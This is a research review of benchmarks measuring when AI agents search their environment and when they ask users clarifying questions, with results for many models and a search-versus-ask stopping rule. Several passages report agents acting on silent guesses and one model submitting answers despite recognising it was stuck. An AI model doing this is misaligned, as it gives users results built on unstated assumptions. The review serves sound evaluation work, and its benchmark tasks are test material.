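The judge's instructions define an "unnecessary" question as one whose answer is already in the task prompt. The judge also counts repeated questions as excessive, along with sets of three or more that bring little benefit. Under these rules, "Which file sets the timeout?" doesn't count as unnecessary if the prompt doesn't name the file, even when a search would find it at once. The 38% is therefore not the rate of questions the agent could have answered itself.

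Pu and colleagues have a label for questions that the agent could have answered by exploring, but they count these questions as poor targeting. That category also includes failing to ask about critical information, so its totals, between 35% and 47% of tries, don't show how often agents asked questions they could have answered themselves. The label also applies only to deleted information that a language model had rated as possible to recover. Neither label clearly covers a question about a fact that was in the files all along and never in the original prompt.

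The simulated user also hides how much work such questions make for a real user, because it has only the original prompt and never has to open a folder to find an answer. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that agents can sometimes recover missing information from the environment, and they rely on the benign class to catch these cases. That class shows which gaps the agents could reliably fill without help, but not whether an agent that was allowed to ask looked first.

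In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to prepare a payroll, but the prompt no longer gives the name of the attendance file, april-attendance-data.csv. The language model rated the name as partly guessable. Its instructions illustrate that score with an input file the agent could find by listing a folder. Yet the example gives "Which attendance file should I use?" as a question that an ideal agent should ask. If the folder holds only one attendance file, the agent doesn't need to ask. If it holds files for April and May, the agent could ask which month the user wants, and the user could answer without opening the folder.

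## How well do agents choose between looking and asking?

In LHAW, an agent that asks for the name of the attendance file without listing the folder can still complete the payroll. But in CAR-bench, the in-car benchmark, Kirmayr and colleagues instruct their agents to use every source in the car before asking the driver. An agent fails the task if it asks for something it could have found in the car's own systems, or if it acts before settling what the driver wants.

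### Two versions of a trip to Paris

The benchmark originally had 240 tasks. Kirmayr and colleagues made 50 of them by altering clear tasks to include an ambiguity that the agent has to resolve. In one clear task, the driver asks the assistant to change the destination to Paris and take the fastest route. In the altered versions, the driver mentions only Paris, and the route database has several routes there.

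In one version, nothing in the car shows which route the driver prefers. The simulated driver has instructions to pick the fastest route if the assistant offers several, so the assistant should list the routes and ask. In the other version, the car stores a preference for the fastest route, so the assistant should read it and propose that route. As in the headlight example, the assistant may ask the driver to confirm the route but may not ask the driver to choose one.

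The driver's request is the same in both versions, so the assistant has to read the stored preferences to find out whether it needs to ask.

Kirmayr and colleagues give their agents a fixed order of sources for such cases: the car's rules, what the driver explicitly said, stored preferences, default settings, context such as which windows are open, and finally a question to the driver. If the sources before that question leave one valid option, the agent uses it. If they leave two or more, the agent must ask rather than pick the one that seems best. For example, "close the window fully" needs no question when only one window is open, but "open the window" needs one if none of the sources shows how far.

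An agent must meet six conditions to pass a task. The car must end up in the right state, and it must also be in an acceptable state after every turn, so an agent that opens the wrong window and then closes it fails. The agent must make the look-ups that the task requires, so a lucky guess at a stored preference isn't enough. Its tool calls must be valid, and it must follow the car's rules. Finally, the simulated driver must not report an error, which it does if the agent asks for the detail that the agent has to find out for itself.

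A lucky guess is harder to detect when only the driver knows the answer. An assistant that chose the fastest route to Paris without presenting the alternatives would still leave the car in the right state. It would fail only because the car's rules require it to present them. GPT-5 often broke this rule even when the request was clear.

### How the models did

GPT-5 solved 68% of the ambiguous tasks in at least one of three tries, but only 36% in all three. GPT-5.2 solved the most tasks in all three tries (42%), followed by Claude Opus 4.5 (38%).

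GPT-5 solved 18 of the 50 tasks in every run, 16 in only some runs and 16 in none, for an average success rate of 46%. If it had had a 46% chance on every task, it would have solved about 84% of them at least once and 10% every time. It actually solved 68% at least once and 36% every time, so some kinds of ambiguity must be far harder for it than others. Its success on about a third of the tasks still varied from run to run.

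Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering didn't make it more consistent on ambiguous tasks. When Kirmayr and colleagues gave it a reasoning budget, the share of these tasks it solved at least once rose from 34% to 52%, but the share it solved every time stayed at 22%.

Kirmayr and colleagues then read GPT-5's failures on tasks that it had solved inconsistently or not at all. They attribute about 90% of its failures on ambiguous tasks to "premature actions". In one example, the driver says "Turn on the fan" without giving a level. GPT-5 correctly checks the stored preferences first, but when it finds none, it guesses and sets the fan to level 1 when it should have asked the driver.

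The category combines two opposite mistakes. Kirmayr and colleagues report that GPT-5 often acted on its best guess before gathering enough information and often asked the driver too soon. They don't count these mistakes separately, and they give one combined score for tasks that need a question and tasks that need only a look-up, so the 36% doesn't show whether GPT-5 is worse at looking or at asking.

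The scores measure both good judgement and obedience to one company's rules. Many drivers, for example, would rather have the fan come on at level 1 than answer a question about it. Even a perfect agent would lose some points because of the simulated driver's mistakes. When GPT-5 tried each of the 50 tasks five times, there were four tasks where those mistakes were the only reason it didn't succeed every time.

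### Results from 2026

Newer models did little better without help. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the public tasks, which had grown slightly in number, and it solved 39% of the ambiguous ones in all three tries. GLM-5.2, an open model, solved 48%. Both models scored lowest on ambiguous requests.

Scores rose sharply when developers improved the software around the model. GPT-5.5 solved 95% of the ambiguous tasks every time when given Wu and colleagues' bank of written guidance, but they had developed that guidance from runs on the same tasks. A competition provided a fairer test, because the organisers ran each entry on 30 hidden tasks. Wu and colleagues won it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 70% of tasks of all types in all three tries, compared with 50% without the guidance.

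*Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) describes another entry whose score fell on the hidden tasks. It runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that solved only 12% of the ambiguous tasks on every attempt in Kirmayr and colleagues' tests. Matveev wrote the car's fixed rules into the code of the tools, so that the system doesn't rely on the model to apply them, and left the model to interpret what the driver wants. This system solved 88% of the ambiguous tasks in the public test set on every attempt. Across all types of task, it scored 87% on the public set and 60% on the hidden one. Matveev considers the hidden tasks much harder, but some of the drop may come from developing the system against the public tasks.

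Neither of these papers breaks the hidden score down by type of task. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) do so for their own entry in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*. In their system, Claude Opus 4.8 drafts each action, and a program checks it against the car's rules before it takes effect. On the ten hidden tasks with ambiguous requests, the system succeeded at least once on eight (80%) and every time on four (40%). With so few tasks, the second result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%.

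The entry scored 53% overall, placing between ninth and eleventh of 21. It scored three points above the organisers' baseline, but the baseline's figures match those Wu and colleagues give for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison is probably between different models as well as different systems.

Bouchekir and colleagues explain that their checks helped least with ambiguity because a program can't work out from the conversation or the tool descriptions whether a question was needed. It can confirm that the agent asked a question and received a "yes", and it can block an action until the agent has made a particular look-up. The researchers left the decision about whether a question was needed to a second language model, which was sometimes wrong.

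### HiL-Bench: gaps that only a person can fill

In CAR-bench, an agent can usually find what it needs with one or two calls. Coding and database agents work in much larger environments and may be well into a task before they notice that something is missing. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 tasks of this kind, half coding tasks and half questions to answer from a database.

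Specialists removed or obscured information in complete tasks, creating 1,131 gaps, or nearly four per task. In 42% of the gaps, information is missing, such as how quick a stop has to be in a question about "quick pit stops" in motor racing. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when one requirement gives administrators a special privilege and another source denies it.

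Many gaps become apparent only once the agent starts work. A request for a school's "overall" rating looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven columns with similar labels.

The agent can ask a simulated human questions at any time. A language model compares each question with a list of prepared questions about the missing information. If the question matches one, the agent gets the stored answer; otherwise it is told "irrelevant question". A question gets only one answer, even if it covers several missing details, and a question that is too broad gets none. In a check against human judgements, the model accepted 91% of the questions that people considered relevant. A real colleague would be more forgiving, and would probably give a useful reply to "Which of these columns do you want me to use, and over what period?"

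### How Ask-F1 works

Trinh and colleagues score the agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of questions that hit a gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolved:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and its precision is 4 ÷ 50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or about 14.5%, whereas a simple average of recall and precision would be 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

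Ask-F1 gives wasted questions and missed gaps equal weight, although they have different consequences. In a task with four gaps, one agent might ask eight questions and resolve all four gaps, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Another might ask two questions and resolve two gaps, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%, but only the first can finish the task, because Trinh and colleagues designed every task to require resolving all the gaps.

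### Results by model

The table compares how often agents solved the tasks when they had all the information from the start and when they had to ask for it. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three tries.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
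| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

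The large drops come partly from the design, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent can therefore resolve most gaps and still fail most tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have four on average. If its chance were the same for every gap, it would resolve all four in about 14% of tries and succeed at least once in three tries on about 36% of tasks, close to the 39% it solved. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 would solve less than 1% of tasks, but it solved 17%, so it probably asked about every gap in a few tasks and about none in many others.

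In Trinh and colleagues' results for later models, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the coding tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and recall on those tasks rose from 27% to 55%. GPT-5.5 solved 27% of the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15% of the coding tasks and 39% of the database tasks. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that low scores from early 2026 are a poor guide to how newer models will perform. Training can also teach agents to ask better, and Trinh and colleagues tried this with a reward based on Ask-F1.

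### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failures and found that each family of models tended to fail in its own way.

The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. They asked between one and two questions per task and otherwise worked confidently from wrong beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 had already found that a column called economic_resilience didn't exist in the live database, but still used it to measure "stable economic conditions". More looking would not have helped here, because the agent already had the relevant fact.

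Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, even though it could have asked. It did this in 40% of the database failures in which it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, though that figure is based on only 20 runs. In the coding tasks, Claude asked 4.7 questions per task, more than any of the other three models, but only about a quarter of its questions were about missing information.

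Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions in the database tasks, at 6.6 per task, but many were too broad to get an answer. In the coding tasks, it asked only 2.7 per task.

### Looking shows what to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks without letting it inspect the database or its documentation. It could still read the request and ask questions, but the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

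The agent had to look to find these gaps, even though looking couldn't fill them. An agent that hasn't seen the seven rating columns has no reason to ask which one the user means. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which a careful reader can often spot in the request itself.

This supports OpenAI's instruction that Codex should explore before it asks, even when only the user has the answer. But the experiment covered one model and only the database tasks, and the specialists had deliberately created gaps that exploration would reveal. The strict simulated human may also have widened the difference, because an agent that hasn't seen the database can only ask general questions, which the simulated human doesn't answer.

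### What HiL-Bench leaves out

Trinh and colleagues accepted a gap only if nothing in the environment could fill it. They made sure the answer wasn't in the code, the tests, the database or its documentation, and they removed each repository's version history so agents couldn't find it there. In ordinary work, an agent should read that history before asking.

The test therefore cleanly measures whether agents ask when they have to, but not whether they look when they should, because asking is always right for the gaps that count. An agent that asked about every gap as soon as it noticed it would do very well and could still annoy users with questions about file locations.

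Precision is a weak measure of how well agents choose between looking and asking. If an agent asks where a function is defined, the simulated human calls the question irrelevant and the agent's precision falls. But it falls by the same amount if the question is vague or about a detail that doesn't matter. Claude's 26% precision on coding tasks therefore doesn't show how many of its questions it could have answered by searching the repository.

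### Ambig-SWE: when the user and the files both know

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of coding tasks that human reviewers had judged well specified. A language model shortened each report to a vague summary. The agents then worked with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user who had the full report.

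The simulated user also knew which files needed changing. The agent could have found those files by searching the repository, so the test includes one kind of question that an agent can answer without asking the user.

In the first experiment, the instructions required the agents to ask, because they almost never did otherwise. Asking raised the number of solved tasks for all six models, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, and two older open models, DeepSeek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% and 54%.

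Asking did not save the agents any work. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 65 steps with only the summary, and 75 when it could also ask. When it could not ask, it explored the code at length and tried several solutions. This cost so much that Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran that setting on only 100 of the 500 tasks.

### Can agents tell when they need to ask?

In a second experiment, each agent received either the full report or the summary and could decide whether to ask. The instructions ranged from a neutral reminder that it could ask about anything unclear to a strong warning that its success depended on asking.

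| Model | Didn't ask when it had only the summary: neutral / strong wording | Asked when it had the full report: neutral / strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 66% | 0% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% / 94% | 30% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |

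Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures when the instruction to ask was worded more strongly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama asked more often both when they needed to and when they didn't, DeepSeek asked less, and Qwen never asked. Stronger wording can therefore change how often an agent asks without making it better at recognising when it should.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted questions only in the first three turns, because models that didn't ask early rarely asked later. This limit is a weakness when evaluating agents that look first, since an agent that spent ten steps reading the code and then asked one good question would count as having failed to ask.

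### Questions about file locations

When the agents had to ask, the weaker models were more likely to get file locations from the user. DeepSeek and Llama did so in about 30% of tasks, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 25%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 12% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 9%. In one task, Haiku asked where in the repository to find a piece of code called InheritDocstrings, which it could have found with a text search for that name.

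Yet agents usually did better in the tasks where they got this information. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of them and 38% of the others. Haiku solved 37% and 25%, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% and 61%. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways, and the group for Sonnet 3.5 contained only about 45 tasks. But the pattern makes sense, because a capable agent will probably find the file anyway, while a weaker one may search in the wrong place until it runs out of steps.

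Whether an agent could reasonably have answered its own question therefore depends on how well it searches. A weaker agent is less likely to find the answer and uses more resources searching, so it has more reason to ask. As in LHAW, though, the simulated user makes asking look more useful than it is, because someone who reports a bug often doesn't know which file causes it.

Qwen 3 Coder was the exception, solving 52% of tasks when it got file locations and 55% when it didn't. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that it often got the location from the user and then searched the code for it anyway, so these questions took up the user's time without saving the agent any work.

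Vijayvargiya and colleagues also read samples of the questions. They conclude that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there, while DeepSeek and Qwen asked immediately, partly about details the code would have shown. By one measure, Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions as Qwen did from six.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the instructions told every agent to begin by asking questions and suggested exploring the repository afterwards. An agent that asked at once was following instructions. Qwen also had an extra phase in which it could only ask questions, because it would otherwise have skipped them. It couldn't look before asking its six questions, so they may differ from what it would ask after a search.

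Another doubt is that a model that has memorised a problem can fill in missing information without looking or asking. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-Bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems. Vijayvargiya and colleagues accept that memorisation may have raised some scores in the setting with only the summary.

### Comparing the three tests

The tests differ most in what they do with an agent that takes the wrong route.

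| | CAR-bench | HiL-Bench | Ambig-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the agent fill the gap by looking? | In some tasks | Never | Sometimes, as with file locations |
| Result of asking for something it could have looked up | It fails the task | Its precision falls | The user answers |
| Result of a silent guess | It usually fails, even if the guess is right | It almost always fails | It passes if the code works |

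Only CAR-bench can detect when an agent asks the user for information it should have looked up. It has few such tasks, all in one environment where looking takes a single call to a clearly named tool. It therefore tests whether an agent remembers to check, which is easier than finding one setting among thousands of files. HiL-Bench has larger environments and provides the best evidence that agents fail to ask when they should, but an agent's success there is only weak evidence that it avoids unnecessary questions. Ambig-SWE uses real code and includes both information the agent can find and information only the user has, but it doesn't penalize an agent for asking about what it could have found itself.

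A better test would put both kinds of gap into the same large repository and record what the agent had read before each question. The simulated user should also know only what a real user would be likely to know. If it replied "I don't know, can't you check?" when asked for a file path, an agent that asked too soon would lose a turn and still have to search.

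## When should an agent stop looking and ask?

An agent that searches for something only the user knows will often find something anyway. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) gives an example from DiscoBench, its test of web-search agents. A user asks about an award-winning game by Pathea Games, which has made two, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. The user means *Sandrock* and remembers which prize it won, but hasn't named the prize. An agent may find *Portia* first, and further searches will confirm that *Portia* won an award.

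The rest of the request depends on that game, since the next steps are to find the publisher of an earlier game in the series and then another of that publisher's games. An agent that has picked *Portia* can still find a real publisher at the next step, so it has no sign that it is researching the wrong game. Tao and colleagues call this "silent cascading".

An empty result is a clearer warning. In another task, the user asks about a country known as the "Land of Hajimi", a nickname the researchers made up, so no country fits. Models generally noticed factual errors like this more easily than descriptions that matched several things.

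### Search, ask or answer

DiscoBench has 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, containing 463 ambiguities. In 38% of the ambiguities, several people, works or organisations fit the description. In 27%, the user makes a factual error, and in 24%, the user leaves out a date or version. In the remaining 11%, a standard is unclear. For example, "the top three beer festivals" could mean China's or the world's.

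Each task is a chain of steps. At each step the agent can search the web, ask a simulated user or submit an answer. The simulated user has one clue for each ambiguity and gives it only if the agent's question addresses that ambiguity. A wrong answer ends the task, while a lucky guess lets the agent continue but counts as a missed ambiguity.

Tao and colleagues ran the test with two sets of instructions. The "neutral" set doesn't mention that requests may be ambiguous, but it does tell agents to ask if their search results don't identify a single answer. The "guided" set adds that requests often fit several candidates, and that an agent should ask if it finds two instead of picking one. The table gives the neutral result first. Like Ask-F1, detection F1 combines precision and recall, but it measures whether the agent asked at the ambiguous steps and not at the clear ones.

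| Model | Correct final answers | Detection F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% / 50.2% | 61.9% / 73.9% | 0.84 / 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% / 53.1% | 64.5% / 75.6% | 0.81 / 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% / 38.9% | 48.9% / 68.9% | 0.58 / 1.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5% / 38.9% | 48.6% / 63.7% | 0.64 / 1.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.4% / 35.1% | 42.4% / 71.0% | 0.54 / 1.14 |
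| GLM 5.1 | 28.4% / 38.4% | 44.2% / 69.8% | 0.49 / 1.19 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 24.2% / 28.4% | 47.2% / 59.5% | 0.60 / 1.04 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 16.1% / 24.2% | 40.0% / 62.1% | 0.34 / 0.70 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1% / 15.2% | 39.6% / 52.4% | 0.61 / 1.10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 12.3% / 14.6% | 16.0% / 51.8% | 0.07 / 0.42 |
| Mean | 28.6% / 33.7% | 45.3% / 64.9% | 0.55 / 1.05 |

The reminder nearly doubled the number of questions and raised detection F1 by about 20 points, but raised accuracy by only five. As in HiL-Bench, one missed ambiguity can make an agent fail a task. With the reminder, Claude Opus 4.7 detected far more ambiguities but finished slightly fewer tasks.

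Much of the difficulty still comes from ambiguity. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81% of the questions correctly when Tao and colleagues removed the ambiguities. But asking couldn't replace searching: when the models could ask but not search, Gemini's accuracy fell to 20% and Doubao's to 2%.

Most models asked good questions when they asked at all. With the neutral instructions, 79% to 95% of the steps where a model asked something included a question about the right ambiguity, depending on the model. Qwen had the highest share, but it asked just 15 or so questions in 211 tasks.

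### Did more searching make things worse?

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models all reached. On average, the agents searched and then asked at 32% of these steps, and passed 93.4% of those. At 31%, they made at most three searches and answered without asking, and passed 56.5%. At 35%, they made more than three searches and answered without asking, and passed 51.9%. They almost never asked before searching.

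Agents passed slightly less often after long searches than after short ones. This held for eight of the nine models, though the gap for one of those eight was only 0.3 points. The extra searches may not have caused the difference, because the agents chose how long to search and probably searched longest at the hardest steps. But the extra searching doesn't seem to have helped much, since both pass rates are close to what an agent would get by picking at random between two candidates.

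The gap between agents that asked and agents that didn't is much larger. Tao and colleagues suggest that an agent that searches repeatedly has often already found several candidates, and fails because it doesn't ask about what it is unsure of. That would resemble the HiL-Bench runs in which Claude recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

### How far the results transfer

DiscoBench made its tasks ambiguous in ways that would require agents to ask the user. It usually removed or weakened the detail that identified the right candidate, then kept that detail as the user's clue. It also checked 314 draft tasks, partly by having an agent attempt each one with up to 25 web look-ups and no chance to ask. It removed 78 drafts, most of them because common sense alone would expose the user's factual error. At the remaining ambiguous steps, an agent was unlikely to find the missing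 clue however long it searched.

An agent doing ordinary work doesn't know whether it is in that position. Its fifth search might find the decision in a meeting note. DiscoBench's simulated user also always had a clue that settled the ambiguity. A real user who half remembers a game may not remember its prize, so agents would probably score below 93.4% with real users.

The results support asking the user when a search turns up several candidates that fit equally well. They don't show how many searches an agent should make before asking when it finds nothing.

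### Models that recognise ambiguity but don't ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that recognise an ambiguous question also ask about it. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of questions that people had already sorted into clear and ambiguous. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. They did both tasks with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages.

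Nine of the ten models correctly labelled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions without passages. But when they had to answer the same questions, none of the ten asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time.

The word "knowing" slightly overstates how well GPT-4o detected ambiguity. It labelled 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but it also labelled 62% of the clear ones ambiguous, so its labels are less useful for deciding when to ask than the 80% suggests. The models also had instructions to answer and no special tool for asking, so an agent with such a tool would probably ask more often.

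The retrieved passages made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 4.9% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 2.4% with them, or about 28 questions and 14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and the average for all ten models fell from 1.2% to 0.4%. Seven of the models had asked in fewer than 1% of cases without the passages, so their rates could hardly fall further. The effect is large in relative terms but tiny in percentage points, and the models are old. The effect makes sense, though, because a passage about the 1982 film gives the model an answer without showing that the user meant that film.

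A study of models with a search tool supports the same conclusion. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Searching raised accuracy on the answerable ones from 55.5% to 68.8%. But on questions with missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", the models asked, declined or expressed doubt 27.7% of the time without search and only 22.0% with it. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than a third of that drop.

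Xie and colleagues also varied how many searches one model, o4-mini, could make. With more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven, while it declined to answer the unanswerable ones less and less often. Models declined more often when the retrieved text contained direct evidence that the question had no answer. Agents will seldom find such evidence, since people rarely write down that they haven't decided something yet.

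### A stopping rule

A failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the environment, and an agent can use this to decide when to stop searching. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the answer is there, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is. Suppose also that a search has a burden of 1 and a question has a burden of 5, measured in the same unit.

If there is a 70% chance that the answer is there, and a 50% chance that a search finds it when it is, the first search has a 35% chance of success (0.7 × 0.5). The remaining 65% consists of a 30% chance that the answer isn't there and a 35% chance that the search misses it. After a failed search, the chance that the answer is there is therefore 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 54%. Each success saves a question, which is worth 5, so the expected benefit of a search is 5 times its chance of success.

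| Failed searches so far | Chance the answer is there | Chance the next search finds it | Value of the next search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 35% | 1.75 |
| 1 | 54% | 27% | 1.35 |
| 2 | 37% | 18% | 0.92 |

After two failed searches, another isn't worth the effort, so the agent should ask the user. The agent only needs to consider the next search when deciding, because each failure lowers the value of searching again, so if the next search isn't worthwhile, later ones won't be either.

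Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the general formula. If *p* is the initial chance that the answer is there and *α* is the chance that one search finds it if so, then after *k* failures the next search succeeds with probability:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

They prove that an agent with no other work left can simply ask once its failures reach a certain number, which depends on the costs. In the example above, if the user is away and a question costs 15, the agent should search four times before asking. If the chance that the answer is there starts below 40%, it should ask at once. Mistaken findings are a reason to ask sooner. If one finding in 20 is wrong and each wrong one costs 30 to fix, a successful search saves only 3.5, and the agent should ask after one failure.

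In practice, a developer won't know that the chance is 70%, but could estimate it from how often agents found the answer in similar tasks. A rough estimate may be enough. When Wang and colleagues gave their own, more complex method wrong values for these chances and for how often the user was available, its average cost stayed within 1% of the optimum, although in the worst case it was about 10% above.

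### When searches are not independent

The rule assumes that each search is independent of the last, but agents often repeat nearly the same search. An agent that looks for "timeout" and then for "time-out" in the same files will probably miss a setting called "session_ttl" both times. If the second search has only a 10% chance of finding what the first one missed, it is worth 0.54 × 0.1 × 5, or about 0.27, so the agent should ask after one failure.

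A failed search in one place can instead raise the value of searching another. Suppose the answer has a 35% chance of being in the configuration files, a 35% chance of being in the issue tracker and a 30% chance of being in neither, and one search of the right place is certain to find it. The first search is worth 1.75, as before. If the answer isn't in the configuration files, the chance that it is in the tracker rises to 54%, and searching there is worth 2.69. If that search fails too, further searching is worth nothing. An agent should therefore count the places it has properly checked, not the searches it has run.

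The rule also depends on the agent recognising a failure. The agent that finds *Portia* has no failed searches to count. Wang and colleagues had a language model look for a delivery deadline among outdated and irrelevant documents in simulated purchases. It recognised all 91 successful searches and all 276 failures, but the researchers attribute this to how they designed the documents. Even if no search has failed, an agent should ask when two candidates fit equally well, unless it knows of a source that could tell them apart. Equally good candidates were also a reason to ask in OpenAI's conditions for Codex.

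### What to ask after looking

When an agent asks a question after searching, it should use what it found. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the client "the final report", and the agent finds two files with that label. It could ask, "Which report do you mean?", but it would be better to say, "I checked the project folder and your messages to the client. There are two final reports, from 3 June and 9 June, and only the earlier one includes the cost table. Should the client see the costs?"

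The user doesn't have to search and can point out a place the agent missed, as with the lists of candidates that OpenAI wants from Codex. The agent also explains in its question what depends on the answer. If the two files were identical copies, the answer wouldn't matter and the agent wouldn't need to ask.

The user may not know which candidate is right but may know something that distinguishes them. In the Pathea example, "Do you remember which award it won?" is more useful than "*Portia* or *Sandrock*?" to someone who has forgotten the title. Tao and colleagues instruct their agents to ask about one missing detail at a time, choosing one that distinguishes the candidates.

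*Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a test in which a model asks its questions before any search, also limits each question to one aspect and tells the model to choose those with the highest expected information gain. This is how much the answer should reduce the model's uncertainty. Suppose eight candidates are equally likely. Asking "Is it this one?" gains about 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually be no. A yes-or-no question that splits the eight into two groups of four gains 1 bit. Asking for the year gains 3 bits if every candidate has a different year and the user remembers it. The agent can calculate these gains only if it knows what the candidates are. *InteractComp* (2025), an earlier test of search agents, allows only yes-or-no questions, so no question can gain more than 1 bit on average.

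### Is a fixed search limit too crude?

A developer could turn the stopping rule into a simple instruction, such as "search twice, then ask", but the right number of searches may vary too much between tasks. Wang and colleagues tested a similar rule in 864 simulated cases, each with three or four agents sharing one user. Each agent did whatever work it could, searched once and asked the user only if the search failed. On average, the rule's total cost was 43% higher than the best possible policy's, compared with 31% higher for always asking without searching. The fixed rule did worst when the answer was unlikely to be in the records or when the user was always available, because the agents should often have asked sooner in those cases.

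The limit should also depend on what is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how much a missing detail helped when agents received it at different points in a task. In one set of tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, counting the best of three tries. The success rate was 50% for agents that learned it 30% of the way through and 40% for those that never learned it. Details about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost their value more slowly. An agent unsure of the goal should therefore ask after a brief look, while one that lacks a file name can search for longer. In a separate trial of 300 sessions, only two models asked any questions, on average 43% and 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal.

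An agent may be able to search and ask at the same time. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other useful work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the user can answer while it works. It can also keep searching after asking and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In one of their examples, the best policy is to ask immediately and continue searching while the user is away, stopping after five failed searches. This works only if sending a question barely disturbs the user, who may see the notification even if the agent later withdraws it.

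These are good reasons not to use the same limit everywhere, but a limit can still be useful as a ceiling. In the worked example, the expected total cost is 4.03 if the agent stops after two failures and 4.06 if it stops after three, so the choice between them matters little. A limit of ten raises it to 5.90, which is worse than asking at once. A developer could set a ceiling of two or three separate places and tell the agent to ask sooner if the goal is unclear, several candidates fit equally well, or it can't open the most likely source.

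## How are agents taught to choose?

A developer can write "check two or three places, then ask" into an agent's instructions. Instructions are easy to change and work with models the developer can't retrain, but the agent may not follow them. Developers can also train the agent, which takes far more effort but lets them reward or penalise each question according to how useful it was and how much trouble it caused.

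### Instructions alone

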